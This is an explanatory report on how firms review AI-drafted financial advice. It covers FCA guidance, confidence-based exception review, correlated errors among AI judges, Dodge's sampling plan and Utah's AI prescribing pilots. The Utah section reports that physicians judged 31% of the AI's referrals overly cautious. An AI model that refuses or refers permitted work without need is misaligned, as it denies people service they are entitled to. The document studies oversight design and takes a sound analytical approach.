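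None of this permits a firm to remove people and carry on as before. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers, which are events that oblige staff to refer a case upwards, among the features of firms that the FCA considers to be using AI safely. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) includes "meaningful human oversight" among the FCA's examples of good governance. An advice firm could support a claim of meaningful oversight with records of the errors reviewers corrected, the cases they stopped, and how many planted errors they caught. If a reviewer had approved 4,000 plans without changing one, a supervisor would reasonably want to know whether the plans were sound or the reviewer was not checking them properly.

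The FCA expects controls to be proportionate. Mondaq suggests that parts of the guidance may be less relevant to a firm whose AI has little autonomy and plenty of human involvement, but that expectations are likely to rise as the AI gains autonomy and the business comes to depend on it. A firm that drops prior review would therefore have to spend some of the hours it saves on testing and monitoring.

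Some of the case studies show what can go wrong when firms neglect that work. National Law Review reports that one firm built its product around a single model and had to redesign it when that model was retired. Other firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, or set up governance only after deployment, which left gaps in accountability. By contrast, one firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. Both firms used their people where they could help most, without having them approve every reply.

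### When an agent acts for the client

The FCA followed this on 24 November with a web page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that this applies whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

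Real-time controls are a demanding substitute for prior approval. The firm would need limits that the agent cannot exceed, alarms that somebody answers, and a way to halt transfers within minutes, because reviewing logs a week later can't stop a pension transfer. In her October speech, the FCA's Jessica Rusu also said that agents need continuous and conditional assurance, according to The Paypers. This suggests that a firm's permission for an agent to act should lapse if the conditions for it are no longer met.

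Rusu also said that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports. An adviser who stops a wrong pension transfer just before submission has found a near-miss. If the firm removes that adviser, the transfer may go through, and the firm might discover its mistake only when a client complains. It would need another way to find near-misses, such as holding each transfer for a day and comparing it with the client's file. Otherwise, its incident reports could improve only because incidents were going undetected.

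The client may also have an AI agent. The FCA wants firms to work out how they would recognise one, what consent the client has given, what the agent may do, and how the client can get help if something goes wrong. If the technician's own AI instructed her adviser's firm to sell all her shares, the firm couldn't safely act until it knew whether she had authorised such a sale.

These duties apply to firms that carry out regulated activities, which can include technology companies. The FCA warned in November that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it if its products include regulated services such as advice. The warning coincided with the UK launch of Meta's agent, Muse, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). In the UK, Muse can renew a user's car insurance but, unlike the American version,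 can't read bank balances or investment holdings to give personalised financial guidance.

This regulation doesn't cover a chatbot that gives only general information. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the boundary may eventually have to move, but that he considers this a decision for society and Parliament. For now, the FCA is asking AI providers for clear disclaimers. It is a little odd that an advice firm must answer for an AI it has tested and supervised, while a client who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question may get an answer for which no regulated firm is responsible.

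### Europe and Australia

Under the detailed rules that accompany MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, the investment firm is responsible for assessing suitability, and using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce that responsibility. The rules implicitly allow automated advice, but a firm can't defend an unsuitable recommendation by pointing out that a computer produced it or that an adviser relied on the computer.

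If a firm makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects wholly by automated means, European data protection law also generally lets the client obtain human intervention and contest the decision. UK law contains a similar safeguard. These protections might not cover a recommendation that the client is free to ignore, but they could cover an AI agent's decision to refuse an application or close an account. Where they apply, the firm needs a competent person available for clients who ask, which is far less work than reviewing every case.

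In 2016, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, published Regulatory Guide 255 on digital advice to retail clients. ASIC expects a licensed firm to have people who understand the algorithms and can review the advice they generate. The firm should test the algorithms, review the advice regularly and be ready to suspend the service if it finds an error. ASIC wrote the guide with rule-based software in mind. Reviewers can read that software's rules, sample its advice and identify which rule to fix when they find an error. An LLM has no complete set of rules to read, so reviewers have to rely more on sampling.

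### Whether accountability needs a person at each decision

These laws mostly accept that a firm can be accountable for a decision that no person approved, which many people find unsatisfactory. If an AI puts the technician's money for a house into shares, she will want somebody to explain why, and telling her that the system meets the firm's risk appetite does little to explain the decision.

The case for having a person at each decision rests partly on how organisations behave. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* identifies a problem for firms' leaders, which is that responsibility for an AI system, and knowledge of it, is typically spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments, and nobody sees the whole. Betterment's clients suffered from this division when engineers changed the software and compliance staff left the old statements in place. If an adviser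 signs each plan, the client at least knows who is responsible for it. The adviser also has a licence to lose, and may refuse to send something that every department has approved. Mihaela Nistor, chief risk officer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls a firm's culture "a backup system for judgement," and it is difficult to see how that backup could work if no employee ever saw a client's plan.

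But a signature can also put blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. An adviser who must approve 60 AI plans in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If she misses an omission, the firm can discipline her and not the manager who set the quota. The client then knows who approved the plan, but that adviser could not have fixed the cause of the error.

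Individual approval would also have missed some of the worst failures described earlier. At Schwab, the people who could have prevented the harm were those who chose the cash levels and approved what the firm told clients. Making a senior manager answerable for the design puts responsibility at the level where the firm makes those decisions.

A weakness of holding one person answerable for the system is that clients can be harmed without anyone being personally at fault. Suppose the manager tests the AI properly, samples its work and responds quickly to faults, but ten plans in 10,000 are still materially wrong. She has taken reasonable steps, so the FCA has no reason to punish her. The same problem arises with careful human advisers, who also make occasional mistakes that don't deserve punishment. The ten clients most need the firm to find them, admit the error and put it right, and the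 firm can owe them this even if nobody is to blame.

So accountability doesn't require a person at each decision, provided that the manager answerable for the system has real control over it. She needs the authority to switch the AI off, the budget to test it, and error figures that don't come only from people whose bonuses depend on the launch. When the technician complains, she should be able to find the recording, the version of the model, the facts it used and the reason for the recommendation, and then search for other clients affected by the same fault. If she can do none of this, naming her as the person responsible provides no more accountability than the hurried adviser's signature.

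For some decisions, the best evidence is still something a person knows but hasn't written down. An adviser who has known a couple for 15 years may realise that the husband is answering every question for his wife, which no log will show. A manager responsible for 10,000 plans can't make up for the lack of that knowledge by supervising well. The firm has to record it before the AI drafts the plan, or have the adviser review the plan afterwards.

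## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Where the law lets a firm decide what to review, its advisers can read only the drafts that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. In this approach, called exception review, software flags drafts using a rule or score, an adviser checks the flagged drafts, and the rest go out unread. How well this works depends on how accurately the software flags the drafts that need checking.

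Suppose an AI writes 10,000 plans and 100 of them contain a material error. The software flags 2,000 plans for review, including 80 of the faulty ones. If advisers catch 60% of the faulty plans they review, they catch 48, and the other 52 of the original 100 reach clients. If they reviewed every plan and caught errors at the same rate, they would catch 60 and miss 40. Reviewing only the flagged plans therefore saves 8,000 reviews but lets 12 more faulty plans through. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing which plans to review, all using assumed figures.

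| What advisers read | Plans read | Wrong plans among them | Caught | Reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A random fifth | 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 88 |
| A fifth chosen by a weak filter | 2,000 | 45 | 27 | 73 |
| A fifth chosen by a good filter | 2,000 | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The break-even error rate for a $10 review and a $2,000 error was about 0.8%. With the good filter, 4% of the flagged plans are wrong, so reading one saves $48 on average. Only 0.25% of the unflagged plans are wrong, so reading one saves $3. But if each error cost $50,000, reading an unflagged plan would save $75, and the firm should keep reading every plan.

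Advisers using the good filter may catch more errors than the table shows, because people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are more common. One in 25 flagged plans contains an error, compared with one in 100 plans overall. If the advisers' detection rate rose from 60% to 75%, they would catch 60 errors, as many as by reading every plan.

### What can trigger a review

Fixed rules flag a case based on how much harm a mistake would do. A firm could send an adviser every plan that moves more than $25,000, involves a guaranteed pension, concerns a recently bereaved client or takes an irreversible step. Such rules are easy to test and to explain to a regulator, and they apply however confident the AI is. The amount alone would trigger a review of the technician's 401(k) transfer. But rules can act only on recorded facts, so a rule that flags any client who needs more than $20,000 within three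 years will not flag her if the meeting summary left out the $60,000.

The model's confidence can flag doubtful drafts that no rule anticipated. The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. Some suppliers provide the probability that the model assigned to each fragment of text.

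Software can check a draft by recalculating the figures, looking for a source for each claim, or having a second model read it. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind from the Singapore bank OCBC, for values that an AI reads off financial documents. The filter checks whether each value appears legibly on the page and whether its position matches that in similar documents. It also tests whether net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether an account number passes its built-in checksum. A second model reads the page as well, and a statistical model combines all the results into one probability that the value is right.

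On public collections of invoices and advertising orders, this filter could approve 49 to 72% of the values without human review, with errors in at most 10% of those approved. Filtering by the AI's own confidence could approve only 0.1 to 7% at the same error limit. But an error rate of 10% would be far too high for account numbers, and Jin and colleagues regard a single wrongly approved value as a critical error. A retirement plan also gives the filter less to check, because no checksum can show whether a portfolio suits the technician.

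In some doubtful cases, asking the client a question helps more than sending the case to a reviewer. Bakshi and colleagues used such a question to catch mistaken answers about risk.

### Choosing the threshold

Once each draft has a score, the firm has to choose a threshold. Drafts that reach it go out, and the others go to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow weighed the loss from an error against the loss from declining, much as the break-even rule weighs errors against reviews.

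A threshold can be judged by its coverage, the share of drafts that go out without review, and its selective error, the share of those drafts that are wrong. In the example with the good filter, coverage is 80% and selective error is 0.25%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score helps identify wrong drafts, also lowers selective error. A firm can calculate both figures for every possible threshold on old cases where it knows the right answer, then choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage with an acceptable selective error.

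The firm also has to count the drafts that people review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, combine the two groups:

share right overall = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of unreviewed drafts that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed drafts that are correct after review. In the example, 96% of flagged plans are correct before review and advisers fix 60% of the remaining 4%, so *h* is 98.4%. The overall share of correct plans is 0.8 × 0.9975 + 0.2 × 0.984, or 99.48%, which again leaves 52 wrong plans in 10,000.

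Chatrath and colleagues tested their method on 16 AI systems that audited medical records, using each system's stated confidence as the score. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of AI and human review to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen GPT-5.4 and needed a third more review. The review percentages depend on an assumption about how accurate the human reviewers would be. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers may do worse on the cases a filter sends them, which tend to be hard.

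A threshold may do well by chance on the cases used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore fix the threshold, test it on new cases, and accept it only if a cautious estimate of its performance on them meets the target.

### What a model's 95% means

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. A firm needs good calibration if it sets a review threshold in advance, for example by reviewing every draft scored below 95%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports that earlier research generally found models' stated confidence to be too high. The scores can also bunch together. *PRAIB* (2026) had LLMs review scientific papers and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Most models gave almost only 4s and 5s, and none gave 1 or 2 more than about 0.2% of the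 time, whereas human reviewers used the whole scale. With scores like these, an advice firm that reviewed only drafts rated 1 or 2 would review almost none.

A firm can correct inflated confidence scores. If drafts marked 95% turn out to be right 85% of the time, software can relabel them as 85%. But *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026), which studies LLM confidence in financial decisions, points out that this leaves the drafts in the same order, so a firm that always reviews the most doubtful fifth would still review the same drafts. Even well-calibrated scores can be useless for sorting. If a model claims 99% confidence in every draft and is right 99% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which drafts are wrong.

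Conformal risk control sets the threshold using cases that people have already checked, instead of relying on the model's own percentages. The firm measures how many errors each threshold would let through in those cases and chooses one that keeps the expected error below a set level, such as 1%, with an allowance for the limited number of cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method, which calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. The OCBC filter uses a similar procedure.

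These guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the checked ones, so a change in tax law or an update to the model can invalidate them. They can also mask a high error rate in one type of plan, such as those with inherited accounts, unless the firm sets a separate threshold for that type, as Jin and colleagues do for each type of field. Strict targets also require a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that no more than 0.25% of unreviewed plans are wrong, a firm would have to check about 1,200 of them and find no errors.

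Results in finance have been mixed. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that substantial automation was possible on one set of financial questions but little was possible on another. On a third, the AI could meet the error limit only by answering almost none of the questions on its own. No single model or way of measuring confidence was reliably best. The paper recommends letting AI clear routine questions and having people handle every case it refers to them.

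*Pinocchio* (2026) proposes accepting confident outputs without review, sending uncertain ones to a junior analyst and sending the least certain to a senior one. That would be a sensible way to divide work in an advice firm. But people still had to review 78 or 79% of the outputs, depending on the model, to reach 95% accuracy.

### Errors made with confidence

In the worked example, the filter passed 20 wrong plans. Even advisers who caught every error in the plans they reviewed would miss those 20, because they would never see them. The firm would discover such errors only by checking a sample of unflagged plans.

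In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how common these errors are when small LLMs answer numerical questions about company filings. Wang asked each question eight more times and counted an answer as confident if all eight attempts agreed with it. On the harder of two tests, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three models, with 69.9% of its answers right, but all eight attempts agreed with nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary between attempts, but does little to catch a model that picks the right figures and applies the wrong formula every time.

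Wang also tested what share of Qwen3-8B's errors each filter would flag if people reviewed a fifth of the answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true flagged 37% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. The best method flagged 45%, the figure used for the weak filter in the table. That method reads the model's internal activity as it writes, so the firm must run the model itself, but most advice firms rent theirs from a supplier. About 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so even a perfect filter could have flagged only two-thirds of the errors. Filters might therefore do better with a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes, but a firm that assumes its filter will flag 80% of errors should have evidence for it.

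Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The lowest rates listed in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

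These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra was not wrong 59% of the time overall. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 177 of the other 300. The one with a rate of 4% gives 12 wrong answers and leaves 288 blank or incomplete, which software can easily pass to an adviser. The second model is far better suited to exception review, even though both get the same number right. The test measures recall of facts, and a model may guess less when it has the client's records, so a firm should measure this rate on its own cases.

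### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

If two models were each wrong on 1% of plans and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on one plan in 10,000. In practice, their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is substantially higher among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying design. A second excellent model may therefore catch fewer of the first one's errors than a firm expects.

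Statisticians can express the overlap as a number of independent opinions. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLMs that judged other models' work, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, there would have been fewer than one such item. At a correlation of 0.39, a second model adds less than half of an independent opinion.

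Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built for scoring and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders who set the standard, but the paper could not separate their effects.

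Two models may also agree simply because they read the same faulty record. If the transcript of the technician's meeting wrongly says "sixteen thousand", both will approve a plan that sets aside $16,000. Checking the recording could reveal the mistake. The OCBC results also suggest that fresh evidence is more useful than a second model's opinion. Once the filter was checking values against the page and against each other, adding the second model changed its ability to tell right values from wrong ones by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. Disagreement between two models is still a good reason to call an adviser, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the adviser isn't needed.

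### An AI reviewer that can only restrict

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a design that combines several of these filters and has no adviser. A customer types a goal, such as buying a house in three years, and the software matches it to one of six investment mandates. A model trained on market data then proposes which shares to buy, hold or sell.

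An LLM reviews each proposal after looking up news, earnings dates and recent prices. It can flag a trade or change it to "hold", but it cannot suggest a trade of its own, turn a purchase into a sale or loosen a limit. It must block a trade if the share price has moved by 10% or more in ten days, or if the company will report earnings within two trading days. Ordinary code recalculates the price move and overrules the LLM if it has classified the move wrongly. Separate limits cap each order at $5,000 by default, restrict how much a customer can hold in one stock, slow the investment of idle cash and halt trading after a large daily loss.

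Because the reviewer can only restrict what the first model proposes, its errors can't create a new trade, but they can still do harm. If the technician had to sell shares to pay for the house and the price had just fallen by 10%, the reviewer would block the sale and leave her money at risk. It also mainly checks market conditions, so it could approve buying a steady, well-known share with money she needs in two years. The $5,000 cap limits the damage from one order, but 12 such orders would use up the $60,000.

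If the reviewer fails or is switched off, proposals go ahead unchanged. Pishehvar calls this fail-safe because the customer's confirmation and the fixed limits remain in place. In one example, the news and earnings look-ups had failed, and the reviewer reported the failures and used price movements alone. An advice firm would be safer holding any proposal that missed a check until that check had run.

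### Whether a customer's click is review

Pishehvar's design treats the model's output as a proposal, which the customer must confirm before any trade reaches the brokerage account. The screen shows the proposed change, the reasons for it and its effect on the customer's tax, and a daily email lists the proposals still awaiting confirmation. Whether customers would refuse a bad proposal is unknown, because the system has had no real users and has traded only with simulated money. Pishehvar plans a pilot with roughly 10 to 50 people to record how often they confirm or override the system's proposals.

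A customer's click shows consent, but it counts as review only if she has a reasonable chance of finding a mistake. The technician could stop a plan that described her $60,000 as long-term savings if the screen said so plainly. She could also correct her tax rate, which the design lets customers see and edit. But she would still find it hard to spot a bad comparison of funds or fees, and after months of sound daily proposals she might stop looking, as advisers can.

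A firm would learn more by asking the customer for a fact than by asking for approval. Before a purchase, the screen could ask, "How much of this money will you need in the next three years?" and leave the answer box blank. If the customer typed $60,000 and the plan had set aside nothing, software could hold the order and alert an adviser. The question would work even if every model had been given the same faulty summary, because the customer would answer from memory.

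## How review can be reduced in stages

An advice firm that reads every AI draft builds a record of how often its advisers had to correct one. If the record is good enough, and the law allows it, the firm can move from prior review to sample review, in which somebody checks a share of the drafts, usually after clients have received them. Engineers worked out rules for making and reversing this kind of change in the 1940s. Utah is now trying something similar with prescriptions written by AI.

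### How many clean cases are enough

If advisers review 100 plans and find nothing materially wrong, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3%. An AI that gets 3% of its plans materially wrong would still pass all 100 reviews about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The same reasoning works for any number of cases. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives, to a close approximation,

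highest plausible error rate = 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a firm needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 0.1%. A single error in those cases raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the firm would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.1%. Even an AI that gets only one plan in 5,000 wrong has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 plans and failing the test.

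The rule holds only if reviewers find every error. If they find only 60%, then 3,000 cases with no errors found show that the error rate is below about 0.17%, and it takes 5,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A firm can't interpret its record unless it has measured its detection rate, for instance by planting errors, because an adviser who approves everything unread will also report no errors.

A firm also needs a longer record when errors cost more. To show that the error rate is below the break-even rate, it needs about 3*L*/*r* clean cases, where *L* is the average loss from an uncaught error and *r* is the cost of a review. The detection rate cancels out because weak reviewers make the record less informative, but their reviews are also worth less. With the $10 review and the losses assumed earlier, the firm needs 150 meeting notes, 600 tax calculations or 15,000 pension transfers. Five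 advisers who each handle 60 cases a year would need two years to reach 600 and 50 years to reach 15,000. Small firms could pool their records through a supplier, but only if they used the model in much the same way.

The best models are far from getting 600 tax returns right in a row. In DAPLab's test, the best model got the final outcome wrong on about 18% of returns, so its chance of getting even 20 right in a row was about 2%.

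### Dodge's sampling plan

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* in 1943. He wrote it for factories where items come off a line one after another, with no natural batches to accept or reject. It has three steps:

1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
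3. As soon as a checked item turns out to be bad, go back to step 1.

With *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1, an advice firm would read every draft until 100 in a row were clean, then read a random tenth until it found an error. If the error rate *p* stays constant, the share of drafts the firm inspects in the long run is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

The term (1 − *p*)ⁱ is the chance that 100 drafts in a row are clean. When it is close to zero, the firm rarely leaves step 1 and *F* is close to 1. As it approaches 1, the firm spends most of its time sampling and *F* approaches *f*.

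The table shows results for three error rates, first with perfect reviewers and then with reviewers who find 60% of errors. It assumes that reviewers check drafts before use and correct every error they find.

| AI's error rate | Inspected, perfect reviewers | Wrong drafts reaching clients | Inspected, 60% detection | Wrong drafts reaching clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 70% | 2.9% |
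| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 17% | 0.90% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 11% | 0.09% |

The plan is attractive because nobody has to know the error rate in advance. Advisers go on reading nearly everything a poor AI writes because it keeps failing step 1, but they can soon check a good one more lightly.

With perfect reviewers, more wrong drafts reach clients at an error rate of 1% than at 5%. An AI that gets 1% wrong has a 37% chance of getting its first 100 drafts right, and after that the firm reads only a tenth of its drafts. The share of all drafts that go out wrong peaks at 1.1%, when the AI's error rate is about 2.1%. Dodge designed his plan around this maximum. A firm decides what share of wrong drafts it can tolerate and picks *i* and *f* to match. A maximum of 1.1% might be acceptable for meeting notes but would be far too high for pension transfers.

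The ceiling depends on reviewers catching every error. If they catch only 60% and the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong, more than ten times as many bad drafts reach clients as the ceiling allows. These reviewers miss errors in the drafts they read, and they also end full checking too early.

Later versions changed how quickly a firm increases or reduces its checks. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed continuing to sample after one error and returning to full checking only if another appeared soon after. Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon added further levels of sampling in 1955, so that a firm could go from checking a tenth of items to a hundredth after another clean run, and move back one level after an error. An advice firm could sensibly use the milder rules for small errors and Dodge's original rule for serious ones.

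### Why AI drafts strain the plan

Dodge assumed a stable process in which each item has the same small chance of being bad, regardless of whether the previous item was bad. An AI that writes financial plans can break that assumption in several ways.

If a supplier updates the model, the firm's record describes a version it no longer uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the firms the FCA considers safe users of AI manage their suppliers closely enough to plan for model updates. The Paypers reports that other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Rerunning old cases on the new version helps, but it reveals only the kinds of fault those cases contain, so it would be safer to follow it with a new period of full review.

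The right answer can also change while the model stays the same. If Congress changes a tax rule effective 1 January, a draft that would have been correct in December is wrong in the new year, no matter how long the model has gone without an error.

Clients also change, and the firm may have reviewed few plans like the new ones. Among 3,000 plans with no errors found, perhaps 20 involved an inherited account. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 15% for those 20 plans, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000. The firm should keep a separate count for each kind of case, although each count will then grow more slowly.

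Finally, one fault can affect many drafts. If a firm samples a fraction *f* of its drafts after use and its reviewers find a share *d* of the errors, the number of clients who receive a faulty draft before anybody catches one is, on average,

1 / (*f* × *d*)

If reviewers check 10% of drafts and catch 60% of the faulty ones they check, the AI will have produced about 17 faulty drafts, on average, by the time one is caught. The number is the same whether the fault affects one draft in 20 or one in 2,000, because a rare fault harms clients more slowly but also takes longer to find. Seventeen wrong meeting notes would be a nuisance, but 17 plans that each cost a client $20,000 would cost clients $340,000 in total. Once a reviewer has caught one, however, the firm can look for the rest.

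### When to bring full review back

Dodge's plan has one trigger, a bad item in the sample. An advice firm needs others because it will often hear about a change before the change causes an error.

| Event | What the firm should review in full |
|---|---|
| A reviewer finds a serious error in the sample | New cases of that type, and past cases that could share the fault |
| The supplier updates the model, or the firm changes its instructions or data | Everything the change could affect |
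| Tax or pension rules change | Cases to which the new rules apply |
| The firm takes on a new kind of client or product | Those cases, starting a new count |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Recent samples, using different reviewers |
| Complaints or near-misses start to cluster | The type of case they concern |

A firm that goes from sampling 10% of its drafts to reading them all immediately needs ten times the reviewing hours, and advisers who can still build a plan themselves. If it has let those people go, its only safe course is to hold the drafts and make clients wait. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems. Spare reviewers are one such option, and a firm could easily cut them by mistake.

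Any affordable sample will miss some errors. A random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any single ruinous plan, so the firm should keep reviewing every case in which a mistake could ruin someone or could not be undone. Whoever draws the sample should choose it at random after the AI has finished, so that neither the adviser nor the supplier can prepare for the check, and should include drafts that a confidence filter has passed as safe. The reviewer also needs the recording of the client meeting, because the drafts alone may not show what the AI left out.

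### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can together relax a state rule for a trial of one product by one company. Each trial can last up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Several companies have used these trials to test AI that prescribes or renews medicines, and the state publishes the agreements.

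The first was Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases of review. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy, check those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

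The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase. The threshold of 250 now applies separately to each group of medicines, so a good record on blood-pressure tablets no longer counts towards ending the review of antidepressants. The office must also approve each move to the second phase.

Utah's AI prescribing pilot started in January 2026, and the state published five months of results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). For the other 9% of recommendations, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Unnecessary referrals therefore made up about 9% of all requests,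 which seems modest for a new system.

A second physician looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases. An advice firm should be wary of counting this way, because it gives the AI two chances to pass. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new medicine, both physicians could have approved the renewal without knowing about it. The state has begun an independent review. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

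The state office said in an early update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic used a published framework to grade disagreements between its AI and the physicians by medical risk, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate." An advice firm could grade corrections to its AI's advice in a similar way, since a run of clean cases means little unless someone has decided which corrections count against it.

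Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, has two targets for how often physicians agree with its AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Agreement must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests, which physicians check in advance, and 99% on the next 1,000, which they check later. Meeting these targets would not establish that the true disagreement rates are below 2% and 1%. Legion could meet the first with four disagreements, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3.6%, and the second with nine, which is consistent with about 1.6%.

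HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the newest pilot, which goes furthest. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients acne treatment prescribed by an AI. The patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The AI scores the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

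| Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it has gone out |
| After 500 | At least 10% of prescriptions, monthly |

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show an error rate below 3%, and 500 would show one below 0.6%. That may be enough for acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

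Fixed rules require Nolla's software to block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a pilot of this kind can leave the first stage only if the AI reaches at least 95% agreement with physicians and misses none of these "hard stops". Companies must report any critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, however much time has passed.

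In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that pilots designed this way make human review episodic instead of continuous. That is true of any sampling plan, so the objection is strongest where a missed error does serious harm. In a commentary cited by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that once a tool has been accepted, its supplier may change it substantially with much less scrutiny. Advice firms that rent their models face the same risk.

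The state has answered some of the criticism. Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Utah is also extending the programme. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports agreements with two health systems for future pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) identifies them as Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

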